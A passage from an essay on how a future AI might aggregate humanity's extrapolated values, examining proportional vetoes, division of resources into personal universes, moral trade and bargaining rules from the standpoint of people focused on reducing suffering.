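A suffering-focused minority that did not help to build the AI has no vote in this check. The check helps them only when the contributors are horrified by the same things, which seems likely for slavery or torture but unlikely for forests. Even if a tenth of the contributors were suffering-focused, they would face the same problem on a smaller scale, because the contributors' vote is itself a coherent extrapolated volition.

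Suffering-focused people could earn a say by contributing. Arbital mentions one measure of contribution that compares what people did with what they could have done, so a poor donor who gave most of their savings might count for as much as a billionaire. But people who want forests on other planets could earn a say in the same way.

The second plan might help the minority more. Imagine that 10% of humanity object to the forests, 40% are callous and 50% are neither. If the AI left out the callous 40%, the objectors' share would rise from a tenth to a sixth. Objectors who cared about nothing else could then outweigh an average stake of up to 0.2 among the rest, compared with 0.11 before. However, the AI would leave out the callous only if the contributors rejected the first plan, and it would still include kind people who love forests.

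The filter might even exclude some of the objectors. Someone with the absolute view and unchecked power might decide alone to stop life from spreading through space. Under Arbital's summary, the filter would exclude only those who both act alone and lack concern for others, so this person's compassion would keep them in. The longer description is less clear, and could exclude people just because they wouldn't extrapolate anyone else. It is also unclear whether "others" includes animals. If it does, the AI would have to leave out part of each person who would keep factory farms running once they had the power to close them.

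After a second refusal, the AI does nothing. This is partly good for the suffering-focused, because the forests go unplanted for now. But the farms stay open, and another project may build an AI without any check.

### A veto for every group

In 1981, the French economist Hervé Moulin proposed a rule that would give the minority a veto. Roughly, any x% of the voters can block x% of the options. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) uses an example with 100 people and three options to show the problem with majority voting. Sixty people rank the options a, b, c, and forty rank them b, c, a. A majority vote selects a, which forty people rank last. If the options are meeting times, the hall will be half empty, and if they are terms for ending an armed conflict, the violence will probably continue.

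With n voters and m options, a group of t voters can block

⌈m × t / n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean "round up to a whole number". The forty voters can block ⌈1.2⌉ − 1 = 1 option, so they block a. Since everybody prefers b to c, the whole population blocks c, and b is left. In a larger case, 10 voters out of 100 can block ⌈5⌉ − 1 = 4 options out of 50.

The subtraction prevents groups from blocking every option. If ten groups of ten each hated five different futures and could block all five, none of the fifty would be left. Under Moulin's rule, they can block at most forty. Moulin proved that at least one option always survives, however the groups form or overlap. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* that he also showed that giving groups a larger share of vetoes would risk leaving no options.

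To block an option, the members of a group must agree on which other options are better. For ten voters to block one future out of fifty, all ten must prefer the same 46 others to it. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows why this is necessary with an example of two voters, one of whom ranks three options a, b, c while the other ranks them c, b, a. Each voter can block their own last choice. If they could also jointly block b because the first prefers a and the second prefers c, no option would remain.

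This matters to suffering-focused voters because they may disagree about priorities. If five of the ten worry most about insects and the other five about digital minds, each half can block two futures. If all ten have different worries and can't agree on any future to block, they block nothing, because a single voter's share of the fifty futures rounds down to zero.

### Who writes the list of futures

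The formula counts options, so a group's power depends on how the future is divided into options. In the table, 100 people choose among invented lists of options. The objectors rank ten "horrors", such as a galaxy full of torture, lowest. Among the remaining futures, they prefer every one without forests on other planets to every one with them.

| List of futures | Total | Futures that 10 people can block | Smallest group that can block every future with forests |
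|---|---|---|---|
| One with forests, one without | 2 | 0 | 51 |
| 4 with forests, 46 without | 50 | 4 | 9 |
| The same 50, with each forest future split into five versions | 66 | 6 | 31 |
| The same 50, with each forestless future split into five versions | 234 | 23 | 2 |
| The same 50, plus ten horrors | 60 | 5, all of them horrors | 24 |

When the only question is whether to plant forests, the proportional veto is a majority vote. When there are more options, nine people can be enough to block the forests, or even two. Anyone who wants the forests can weaken the objectors' veto by listing oak and pine forests as separate options, and the objectors can strengthen it by listing many kinds of desert.

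The horrors cause the problem in the last row. Nobody wants them, but the objectors rank them lowest and have to use up their vetoes on them before they can veto the forests. A galaxy of torture caused a similar problem in the weighted sum. An AI could first remove the futures that everybody rejects, but someone would then have to decide how unpopular a future must be to be removed.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) try to choose a statement that a divided group can accept from the unlimited number a language model can write. They weight each statement by how likely the model is to produce it, instead of counting statements. If the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time, a small minority can block the insults. Splitting a statement into five versions no longer makes a difference, because the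 five versions share the original statement's weight.

But somebody must still choose the weights, and Chooi and colleagues accept that the choice has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. One of their suggestions is to pick a random voter and have the model write from that person's point of view. If an AI listed futures in this way and 60% of them contained forests, only a group larger than 60% of humanity could block every future with forests. Another suggestion would bring back much of the weighted sum, because it gives more weight to options that people like more, so that blocking a popular option takes a larger group.

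Under any of these weightings, a tenth of humanity can block at most about a tenth of the possible futures. This could be enough to prevent something narrow, such as creating minds for torture, but not to keep life inside the solar system if most futures involve leaving it.

### From votes to AI policies

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, apply Moulin's rule to what an AI does. A policy sets the probability that the AI takes each action in each situation, so there are infinitely many policies and they can't be counted. Alamdari and colleagues instead describe each policy by how often the AI would be in each situation and take each action there. With these frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and the size of a set of policies is its share of the volume.

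Each person in turn then removes the part of the remaining shape that they like least, up to roughly 1/n of the original volume. The AI chooses from what is left. With a small allowance for rounding, something is always left, and the chosen policy falls outside every group's proportional veto.

This method needs only people's rankings, so the AI can decide what Alice may block without putting her feelings and Bob's on one scale. But a tenth of the population who find forests slightly dull get the same veto as a tenth who are horrified by them. Volume also depends on how the outcomes are described. If engineers modelled forests in much finer detail than cities, they could change how much of the shape contained forests, much as splitting one option into several changes a list of options.

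Alamdari and colleagues tested several other rules, but not the veto, in a simulation where an AI can inspect only one of five warehouses at a time and people care about different warehouses. The rule that adds up everyone's rewards produced the highest total by almost ignoring one person, which is evidence against simple sums. They also say that their methods need further work to handle more than thousands of people, whereas CEV would have to handle about eight billion.

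Chooi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They had a language model play 100 voters and write 100 statements on each of six political topics, but gave each voting rule only 20 voters and 20 statements. They calculated what fraction of voters they would have to ignore in each group before no group could block the winning statement. For abortion, the average was 0.08% under a veto rule and 8.65% when the statement with the most first choices won. Choosing a statement at random did better than counting first choices, with an average of 6.09%.

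They also asked a language model to write its own common-ground statements. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, its statements on abortion scored between 10.7% and 27.8%, depending on how much information it had about the voters, while the veto rule scored 0.13%. Because the voters were simulated, this is weak evidence about real people, but it is a reason to be wary of relying on an AI to predict what an unusual population could accept.

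Dong and colleagues let voters say which options they find acceptable, and voters may help block only the options they don't accept. They used 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical question. In 50 cases, a rule that allowed every answer acceptable to at least half the voters let through something that a minority should have been able to block. In 52 cases, the veto alone let through an answer that fewer than half accepted.

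Their preferred rule requires half the voters to accept an option and makes the veto slightly stronger. If nine tenths of voters accept everything, the remaining tenth could block a ninth of the options instead of a tenth. But the rule loses Moulin's guarantee, because sometimes no option is acceptable to half the voters.

*k-Approval Veto* (2025) and *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) study families of rules that compromise between majorities and minorities, with a setting, k, that ranges from majority power to Moulin's veto. According to *Regularizing the Veto Core*, people have already applied the proportional veto to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel. These precedents are encouraging for narrow objections, since there are usually many possible sites and each community objects mainly to a few of them.

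### Too much consensus and too little

Any veto that protects suffering-focused people will also protect people they consider disastrously wrong, including those who oppose curing ageing or rescuing wild animals.

Changing how much agreement the AI needs replaces one danger with another. If it needs nearly everyone's consent, a few people can stop almost anything, but if a large majority is enough, 99% of humanity could agree to kill the other 1% for fun. Any threshold that lets a tenth of humanity prevent torture also lets a tenth prevent medicine. The AI cannot ask extrapolated humanity to set the threshold, because it would already need a rule for combining people's answers.

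A rule based on more than the number of people on each side can do better. In the weighted sum, the 1% whose lives are at stake lose only if the killing accounts for more than about 1% of what everybody else cares about. Yudkowsky's original rules distinguish narrow objections from broad ones. But the opponents of a cure for ageing may be as sincere and determined as the opponents of the forests, and they could also present their objection as narrow, since they want to forbid only one kind of medicine.

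If both the suffering-focused and the lovers of wilderness had vetoes, the first group could block new forests on other planets and the second could block any redesign of the forests on Earth. Someone who mainly fears the spread of suffering through space might welcome that result, since other planets could hold far more animals than ours, but someone who mainly wants to help the animals starving today would get nothing. Because a veto can only block changes, it favours people who want to prevent new suffering over people who want to end existing suffering.

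If groups can veto broad classes of futures, they can together rule out every possible future. One group might forbid every future in which life spreads beyond the solar system, while another might forbid every future in which it doesn't, because humanity would then die with the sun. An AI that obeyed both vetoes would have to stand aside, and anyone able to send life beyond the solar system could then decide whether it spreads.

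Moulin's rule avoids this deadlock by letting each group veto only a share of the futures proportional to its size. A tenth of humanity, for example, can remove only a tenth of the futures on the list. This may be too little for people with the threshold view, who may object to almost all of them.

### Rights that clash with unanimous wishes

A more modest plan would give each person the final say over their own affairs. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that even this can conflict with what everybody wants. In an adaptation of Sen's argument, Ruth and Hugo each own a computer that could run a simulated wilderness whose animals really suffer. They have one copy of the program, so at most one of them can run it.

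Ruth puts suffering first. She would like nobody to run the program, but would rather run it herself than leave it to Hugo, because she would keep the herds small. Hugo loves wilderness and wants somebody to run the program, preferably Ruth, since he thinks she would come to love wilderness too.

- Hugo has the final say over his own computer, and he would rather run the program than have nobody run it. That rules out "nobody".
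- Ruth has the final say over hers, and she would rather have nobody run the program than run it herself. That rules out "Ruth".
- Both of them would rather have Ruth run it than Hugo. That rules out "Hugo".

Sen showed that no rule that works for every possible set of preferences can always respect unanimous wishes and also give at least two people the final say over one matter each.

The AI could avoid this problem by ignoring people's wishes about other people's business. Ruth's views about Hugo's computer would then not count, nor his about hers, and Hugo would run the program. This seems sensible for two neighbours who disagree about what to read or wear, but nearly everything the suffering-focused want concerns what happens on other people's farms, planets and computers. An AI that ignored such wishes would ignore their main moral concern, so a right to block other people's wishes about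 oneself would not help Ruth protect the animals either.

Moulin's rule does produce an answer. With two voters and three options, each voter can block ⌈1.5⌉ − 1 = 1 option. Ruth blocks "Hugo" and Hugo blocks "nobody", so Ruth runs the program. The rule is compatible with unanimous wishes because it gives people a share of vetoes instead of a right to decide any particular matter. Ruth can keep the herds small, but she has to use her own computer to run a wilderness she wishes did not exist.

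## Giving each group its own share of resources

Ruth and Hugo have to accept a single outcome because they have only one copy of the program. If each had a copy, Hugo could run his wilderness and Ruth could leave her computer switched off. Under proportional division, an AI would likewise divide the matter, energy and computing power within humanity's reach among groups in proportion to their size, and would follow each group's extrapolated wishes within its share.

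Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, takes this idea to its limit by giving every person a simulated universe, which an AI keeps adjusting to that person's extrapolated volition. Yampolskiy divides aligning AI with humanity into three tasks: learning what each person values, combining those values in a way everybody can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. Yampolskiy thinks the second is the hardest, and probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests, so the proposal skips it. People who want company can share a universe if they agree on common values, and they keep a right to "divorce".

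Division appeals to a minority because no majority can take its share. The determined tenth could lose everything under the coherence rule if the other side's wishes became clearer, or under a weighted sum if the others' average stake rose slightly. With division, 5% of humanity get 5% of the resources however everyone else feels. The AI also doesn't have to measure Ruth's and Hugo's feelings on a common scale.

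### The rules of ELYSIUM

Roko (2024), in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, offered a version with more rules on the forum LessWrong. The name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". The post and the discussion below it give these rules:

- Each person has an Advocate, an AI that represents their interests and builds their utopia.
- People may pool their resources and live together.
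- Nobody may inflict unwanted torture, even if they would enjoy it.
- Nobody may use their utopia as a weapon.
- Any mind that an Advocate creates must enthusiastically consent to its own creation.

One reader added that an AI could simply impose equal budgets of computing power.

Roko hopes that separation will remove most of the need for policing, because most crimes happen between people who live near each other and few people pursue a vendetta across an ocean. Roko admits that preferences about the whole universe are difficult, but thinks they matter less than the wish to have your own volcano lair. That may well be true of most people, but it isn't true of anyone whose main concern is suffering, wherever it occurs.

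### Five regions out of a hundred

Suppose the AI divides everything into 100 equal regions, each of which would contain 1,000 units of suffering if its owners were not suffering-focused. A suffering-focused group makes up 5% of humanity, so it gets five regions and removes all the suffering from them. The total falls from 100,000 units to 95,000, because the group has no effect on the other 95 regions.

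With the same five regions, a religious community that wants only to speak its own language, farm by hand and raise its children in its own faith would have nearly everything it wants. Some members may worry that their children will leave, or wish they could convert the neighbours, but a sixth region would do little about either. The suffering-focused group, by contrast, would value a sixth region as much as the first.

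On the absolute and weighted views, the group has at least prevented a twentieth of the harm. On the threshold view, the future may be as unacceptable as before, because the other 95 regions probably contain many lives that no happiness can make up for. Some members of the group might have no use for their share, except perhaps to trade parts of it to neighbours for restraint.

Yampolskiy claims that personal universes are better for everyone except agents who want other people's universes to suit their owners less well. Ruth is one of those agents. She has nothing against Hugo, but he wants a universe where real predators hunt real deer, and she doesn't want him to have it. Yampolskiy writes that a personal universe need not be "free of perceived suffering and pain", and that its owner may play the villain in it. Ruth would have little to object to if the other inhabitants were characters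 who behave like people but feel nothing. The proposal allows this but doesn't require it.

Division also protects shares that almost everyone would rather take away. If one person in a million wants to create minds and torture them, division without further rules would give about 8,000 such people an eight-billionth of everything each. In a weighted sum they would almost certainly lose, because so many others would object at least a little.

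The same thing happens with much milder wishes. When the AI adds up wishes, a small group that cares a great deal about cows can outweigh billions of people who slightly prefer real beef to a near-perfect substitute. But if each region decides for itself, that slight preference is enough to keep the cows in a region. The suffering-focused group therefore loses its best chance of prevailing in a weighted sum, which was that other people had little at stake.

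Giving each group its own share can even waste the sympathy that other people have. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. In its main example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy filled with simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as one filled with flourishing civilisations, but they value flourishing civilisations in anyone's galaxy. Acting alone, everyone fills their own galaxy with simulations of themselves. If they all switched to flourishing civilisations, each person would have a million galaxies they value instead of one. Even though they value each a thousandth as much, they would be a thousand times better off by their own standards. But each person would prefer the others to switch while they kept their own galaxy for simulations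 of themselves.

Preventing suffering could work in the same way. Suppose that keeping a galaxy free of suffering means giving up a hundredth of what its owner wants from it, and that each owner cares a thousand times more about that sacrifice than about the suffering in any one galaxy. No owner would make the sacrifice alone, but under a rule that bound all million owners, each would gain a thousand times what they gave up. Forethought therefore argues against futures in which individuals have total control of their own resources, and prefers wide ownership combined with a government that can tax people for goods they vote for. It also warns that people might use such a government to keep large parts of space as nature preserves, which Forethought considers worthless and anyone worried about wild animals would consider a disaster.

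### A minimum standard for every region

The obvious amendment is to require every region to meet a minimum standard, such as ELYSIUM's ban on unwanted torture. Somebody has to decide what the standard contains. The figures below are invented, but their order seems plausible.

| Proposed standard | Regions whose owners would accept it |
|---|---|
| Nobody may create minds in order to torture them | 97 |
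| Nobody may keep animals in factory farms | 70 |
| Nobody may create a wilderness with real predators and prey | 20 |
| Nobody may create a life that might fall below the threshold | 6 |

If a standard needs everyone's consent, all four fail. If it needs the consent of 90 regions, only the ban on torture passes, and if it needs a majority, the ban on factory farms passes too. The suffering-focused group can get the last two only if a small minority can bind everyone else. Dividing resources therefore still requires deciding how much agreement is enough, which it was supposed to avoid. The results are also much like CEV's, since narrow objections succeed and broad ones fail. But the group also keeps its five regions, which is more than the coherence rule guarantees.

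Roko suggests that people could negotiate the rules with AI help when ELYSIUM begins, but expects them to haggle over their rights in one another's utopias and admits to having no fully satisfactory answer.

A majority that can set standards for 95 regions can also set them for the other five. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises the concern that a majority might ban the best things the future has to offer, much as rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs. A majority that believed hardship gives life its meaning might likewise forbid any region to remove its children's capacity for agony. The suffering-focused group would then lose the only thing it had gained from the division, which was the ability to prevent agony in its own regions.

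A standard is also hard to word well. Animals cannot consent to anything, so if ELYSIUM's strict-sounding consent rule covers them, it forbids every simulated forest with a deer in it, and Hugo will never agree to the rule. If the rule leaves animals out, it gives them no protection.

Thomas Cederborg, who analyses proposed goals for advanced AI, gave an example in reply to Roko in which a person suffers although everyone obeys the rules. Bob wishes nobody any harm, but it matters to him that an ethical AI built his utopia, and he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic. Bob's Advocate may not torture anyone or create an unwilling mind, so it designs OldSteve, a person Steve might have become. OldSteve believes he has a duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He also suffers horribly, but the suffering comes from the way his own mind works, so no test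 for torture would detect anything wrong. The Advocate can make as many copies of him as it likes. Steve would be horrified, because he regards OldSteve as himself.

Roko replied that the AIs that enforce the rules could be as powerful as the Advocates, but Cederborg's example already assumes perfect enforcement, so stronger enforcement of the same rules would change nothing. Another suggestion was a "cosmic block", which would stop Bob's Advocate from ever learning that Steve exists. Cederborg answered that this would mean deleting every memory of Steve, including other people's conversations about him, and that the Advocate would still want to find heretics. Roko conceded that the Advocate might harm somebody who merely resembled Steve.

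In the end, Roko proposed informed consent, perhaps backed by a test of how much of a mind's existence is miserable. Such a test is close to what suffering-focused people want, but how much misery it permits matters a great deal. If the limit were 5%, a mind that lived for a thousand years could spend fifty of them in agony.

### Paying to switch things off

Roko also suggested a way to interfere with other regions that doesn't require a common standard. Anyone could stop a computation by giving up as many resources as it uses, and the system would then destroy both amounts. Ruth could halt Hugo's wilderness by giving up as much of her own computing power as it uses. Since both would lose resources, they would have a strong reason to negotiate first.

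This rule would favor people who need little for themselves. With five regions, the suffering-focused group could cancel up to five regions' worth of computation elsewhere. If suffering minds took up a twentieth of the other 95 regions, the group could switch off all 4.75 regions' worth and still have a quarter of a region left. If it could stop only whole programs, such as a forest with all its trees and weather, its share would run out much sooner.

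But the rule also lets others attack the minority. Cederborg pointed out that ten people with modest needs could destroy everything owned by nine people they disliked, and lose nothing they cared about. A majority of 55% could burn 45 of its 55 regions to destroy all 45 of the minority's regions, and still have ten to live in. Division appealed to minorities because nobody could take their shares, but under this rule any larger group with resources to spare could destroy those shares.

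### Individual and collective volition

Yudkowsky would start with a collective procedure because it can later leave individuals alone, while separate spheres could never be redrawn. This reason applies directly to dividing resources among groups. He calls the choice a one-way hatch, though he thinks individual volition would make sense as a final arrangement. Any mistake in the initial rules about who counts as an individual, or how individuals may affect one another, would last forever, so the programmers would have to get those rules exactly right the first time.

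His main example is infants. An AI that followed a baby's own volition might turn the baby into the "super-infant" he feared, and would ignore everyone else unless the baby's extrapolated volition required otherwise. He imagines philosophers explaining to the bereft parents why this was right. He raises similar doubts about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what others would call a rescue. He allows that a later civilisation might disagree with him and conclude that infants should go their own way. A collective procedure could still adopt that view, whereas an individual procedure would have adopted it before anyone had thought about it.

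The questioner who wanted people to have power only over themselves objected that libertarianism is about not imposing your will on anyone. Yudkowsky told him to go further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting procedure that allows coercion. He said he would start with individuals if an individual procedure could later become a collective one, but not the reverse. He had once been a strict libertarian who ruled out any touch without consent, but had come to think that much of human nature would disappear without such touches.

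The one-way hatch is a good argument for caution, but a weaker one for trusting the majority. A collective can hand power back to individuals only if the people who control it want to, and a majority that enjoys ruling others may never want to. The designers could instead divide the resources and keep the division reversible, for example by letting 90 of the 100 regions change the rules. But that would also be a collective procedure, and 90 regions could use it to take away a minority's regions.

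Suffering-focused people have reasons to want both a division of resources and a collective procedure. Division protects their own regions from a callous majority. But if nearly everyone came to see wild-animal suffering as an atrocity a thousand years from now, a collective procedure could end it everywhere, whereas strict division would let the few remaining wilderness lovers keep deer and wolves in their own regions forever.

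Infants also pose a problem for division because they can't leave. Roko quotes a scheme by the writer Scott Alexander, in which a central government teaches every child about the other communities and how to reach an official who can help them move. This might help a twelve-year-old escape a cruel region, but it can't help a baby or an animal created to be hunted.

### How large a share

To divide resources by population, the AI needs to know who belongs to the population. The Arbital commenter who listed rival weighting schemes attributes them to five imaginary people. The last column of the table shows what each scheme might mean if 5% of living people prioritize reducing suffering.

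| Who proposes it | Who or what gets weight | Suffering-focused people's share |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Every living person equally | 5 regions |
| Bob | Every creature the AI can plausibly extrapolate | Almost nothing, since animals would own nearly everything |
| Carol, who is rich | People in proportion to their present influence | More or less than 5, depending on whether powerful people agree with them |
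| Dennis, who is old-fashioned | Every human who has ever lived | Under half a region if hardly any of the dead agreed, since they outnumber the living more than ten to one |
| Evelyn, who has many children | People who would have existed in future generations | Less than 5 if people who fear creating suffering have fewer children |

Suffering-focused people might like Bob's rule most, even though it leaves them with the fewest resources, because a deer with its own region would presumably not put wolves in it.

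The commenter thinks none of the five is so obvious that everyone would settle on it. Equal weight for the living might not keep the peace either, though Arbital gives keeping the peace as one reason for it. To avoid a fight over AI, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. Equal weight instead removes most of the influence held by the researchers, investors and regulators who could do the most to wreck the project. The commenter also imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and trying not to be a jerk about it. People would justifiably object both to dividing everything equally among living people and to leaving everything where it is.

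Dividing resources according to people's power to cause trouble would be bad for a small group without money or laboratories, and worse for animals, which have no such power.

Counting becomes harder still once people can copy themselves. Yampolskiy suggests that snapshots of one person at different ages could each live in their own universe. If every copy received a full share, 1% of humanity could make 99 copies each and own just over half of everything. People who hesitate to create new minds would be slow to copy themselves. The AI could prevent this by fixing the list of owners at the start, but then a mind created later, perhaps by someone who wanted to hurt it, would own nothing and have nowhere to go.

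According to the commenter on Arbital's page, the size of a share would hardly matter in a rich enough future to people who just want happy, normal lives. But the commenter notes that many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and that those preferences compete for resources however plentiful they are. If everything grew a thousandfold, the religious community would have far more land than it could ever farm. The suffering-focused group's five regions would also grow, but the suffering in the other 95 would rise from 95,000 units to 95 million.

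## Negotiated compromise between moral views

A suffering-focused group that owns five regions out of a hundred has no authority over the other 95, but it has something to offer their owners. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes how people with conflicting moral views can strike bargains that each considers an improvement. Ord calls such a bargain moral trade if the difference between their moral views makes it possible.

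In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Her friend Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. He eats meat mostly because it is a bit more convenient. Both keep their moral views, but they agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor for as long as Paul eats no meat. Paul thinks a few hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth the inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest price.

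People who want opposite things can trade too, as long as they agree about something else. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to charities on opposite sides of a gun-control bill. The two gifts would largely cancel out, so both would rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies the idea to wild animals. Deep ecologists want to keep ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. In its example, each side has a 50% chance of winning a race to control the future. If victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat 0, each can expect 50. But the ecologists care more about the variety of species than about the number of animals, and more about large, majestic animals than about termites. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting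 with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as complete victory, so both sides would get 60 for certain.

### What five regions can buy

Suppose that removing the suffering from a region reduces its value to its owner by 5%. The suffering-focused group can compensate that owner with 0.05 of a region from its own five. Compensating all 95 owners takes 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 regions, which leaves the group with a quarter of a region. If the loss is 20% instead, the group's five regions can compensate only 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 owners.

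These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Owners value land in proportion to its size, and more land makes up for whatever they lose.
- Each owner accepts exactly what the change costs them and doesn't hold out for more.
- The group needs almost nothing for itself.
- Everybody keeps their promises.
- The new owners can do as they like with the land they receive.

The last assumption is awkward because the group would be giving away land it had kept free of suffering. If the new owners must keep it that way, they need more of it. An owner who loses a fifth of the value of all their land, including the new land, needs an extra quarter of a region to break even, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. At the higher loss, the group can therefore compensate the owners of only 20 regions. At the lower loss, it has to hand over all five of its own.

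The group might have to give up more if owners bargain. An owner who knows how badly the group wants a deal might ask for 0.1 of a region when 0.05 would compensate them for the change. If every owner did this, the group could secure the change in only 50 regions. But owners who already dislike suffering a little might accept less than full compensation.

Some owners may not want land. The religious community that already has room for its farms would gain little from another field. Tomasik warns that offering people money for something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, although they may give it up for something else they hold sacred. An offer of half a region would insult some lovers of wilderness, but they might agree to robot deer on distant planets in return for a promise that nobody will touch Earth's forests.

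The group does have one advantage in bargaining. Tomasik points out that negative utilitarians, for whom reducing suffering is all that matters, don't want to fill the universe with anything in particular, so they can give away most of their resources. He imagines them offering others stars and planets in exchange for replacing computer programs that suffer with ones that don't but need slightly more resources.

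Trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade today. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, and even if he eats no meat, he might have given it up anyway. Ord thinks the second problem is especially hard, because no contract can establish what somebody would otherwise have done. An AI that can extrapolate volitions should be unusually good at working that out. It could also enforce the agreement, so the two sides would mainly have to settle how much each gives up.

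### A parliament of moral views

Landowners can trade what they already own, but if the AI has not divided anything yet, people can trade only their influence over its decision. The hope expressed on Arbital that a few determined animal advocates could protect animals under CEV relies on a model for trading influence. Bostrom (2009) proposed that model in *Moral uncertainty* for a different problem, that of how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is right.

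Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, worked the model out in more detail. It has four steps:

1. Each moral view sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its support. For one uncertain person, support means how likely they think the view is to be right. For CEV, it would mean the share of extrapolated people who hold it.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can swap votes on different questions or propose a compromise that nobody had put forward.
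3. They vote in the belief that a lottery will settle each question, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning.
4. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

The imaginary lottery gives large parties a reason to bargain with small ones. Under ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates out of 100 can ignore the other 49. If they expect a lottery, even ten opponents pose enough risk to justify concessions. The secret fourth step then removes the chance that the lottery picks something almost nobody wanted.

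Newberry and Ord apply the model to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 think only human welfare matters, 30 also count vertebrates such as pigs, 10 count all animals including clams, and 20 believe eating pork is always forbidden. The linguine is acceptable to 50 delegates, more than either of the other dishes. But the ten who care about clams strongly object to it, and nobody strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry, although very few rank it first.

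A small delegation can do better still if it will concede every question but one. Suppose ten delegates oppose forests on other planets. The other 90 belong to two parties of 45, which both mildly favour the forests. The two parties disagree with each other on nine further questions, on which the ten have no opinion. Each party values winning any of the nine at 10 points and having the forests at 5.

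Without a deal, the ten abstain on the nine questions, each party expects to win half of them, and the forests have a 90% chance of winning. The ten then offer one party their votes on all nine questions if it will vote against the forests. The party's chance of winning each question rises from 50% to 55%, so it gains 9 × 0.05 × 10 = 4.5 points. The chance of forests falls from 90% to 45%, so it loses 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 points. The party should accept, and when the AI counts the votes, the forests lose by 55 to 45. The other party would presumably try to offer the ten a better deal, which can only help them.

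This trade works because two large parties want the ten's votes. If the 90 agreed on all nine questions, they wouldn't need ten more supporters, and the ten would have nothing to trade. The ten could vote for things they didn't want in order to win concessions for stopping, but that would be close to extortion.

The ten also need the parliament to consider all the questions together, because nobody could trade votes across questions if the AI held a separate session on each. Newberry and Ord think that a single session on every choice a person will ever face would solve this in theory, but would be far too complicated for anyone to use. A superintelligent AI might be able to run such a session.

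Secrecy is a more serious problem for CEV. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the delegates don't know how the vote really works, because the delegates are imaginary. But CEV is based on what people would want if they knew more, and people who knew more would know that the option with the most votes wins. A united majority would then stop bargaining. The AI could delete this knowledge from the people it extrapolates, much as Arbital would have it delete their worries about the contributors' check. Otherwise it would have to run an actual lottery, which a tiny group could win.

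### How much each side gets

Bostrom calls the parliament a metaphor that leaves a good deal undetermined. In particular, it doesn't specify which of many possible bargains the delegates would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, fill the gap with a rule based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. Among the available outcomes that leave nobody worse off than having no deal, choose the one that makes this product as large as possible:

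(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

Here u₁ is how good the outcome is for the first party, d₁ is how good it would be for them if negotiations failed, and w₁ is their weight, such as their share of the population. The parties' d values together form the disagreement baseline. If any party gains nothing over this baseline, the product is zero, so the rule selects an outcome in which every party gains whenever one exists.

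Suppose the objectors to forests have a weight of 0.1 and the planters have a weight of 0.9. An empty planet is worth 1 to the objectors and 0 to the planters, while a planet with real forests and animals is worth 0 to the objectors and 1 to the planters. A compromise planet with real trees but robot animals that feel nothing is worth 0.7 to each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a set of options with the same values to show why their rule favours compromise.

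Let r be the share of planets that get robots, with real forests on the rest, and let the baseline be zero for both sides. The objectors get 0.7r and the planters get 1 − 0.3r, so the AI maximises

(0.7r)^0.1 × (1 − 0.3r)^0.9.

The product is 0 if every planet has real animals and 0.7 if every planet has robots. It is largest, at about 0.79, when r is a third. Maximizing a weighted sum on the same scale would give the objectors nothing, because each extra planet with robots adds 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 to the sum but subtracts 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

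Without the robots, the AI could only leave some planets empty and plant the others. The same bargaining formula would then give the objectors a tenth of the planets, which is what they would get if resources were divided by population. They do better than that only because somebody thought of using the robots as a compromise.

The rule also doesn't require putting people's feelings on one scale. If the AI multiplied all the objectors' values by a thousand, the product for every outcome would grow by the same factor, so the same outcome would still win. But the rule does require specifying what happens if there is no deal, and this can affect the result more than the weights do.

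| If there is no deal | Value of no deal to objectors and planters | What the rule chooses | Value of the result to objectors and planters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side gets its worst outcome | 0 and 0 | Robots on 33% of planets, real animals on the rest | 0.23 and 0.90 |
| A lottery gives the objectors a 10% chance of deciding everything | 0.1 and 0.9 | Robots on 16%, real animals on the rest | 0.11 and 0.95 |
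| The planters plant wherever they like | 0 and 1 | Real animals everywhere | 0 and 1 |
| Half of the planets stay empty and half get real forests | 0.5 and 0.5 | Robots on 81%, real animals on the rest | 0.57 and 0.76 |
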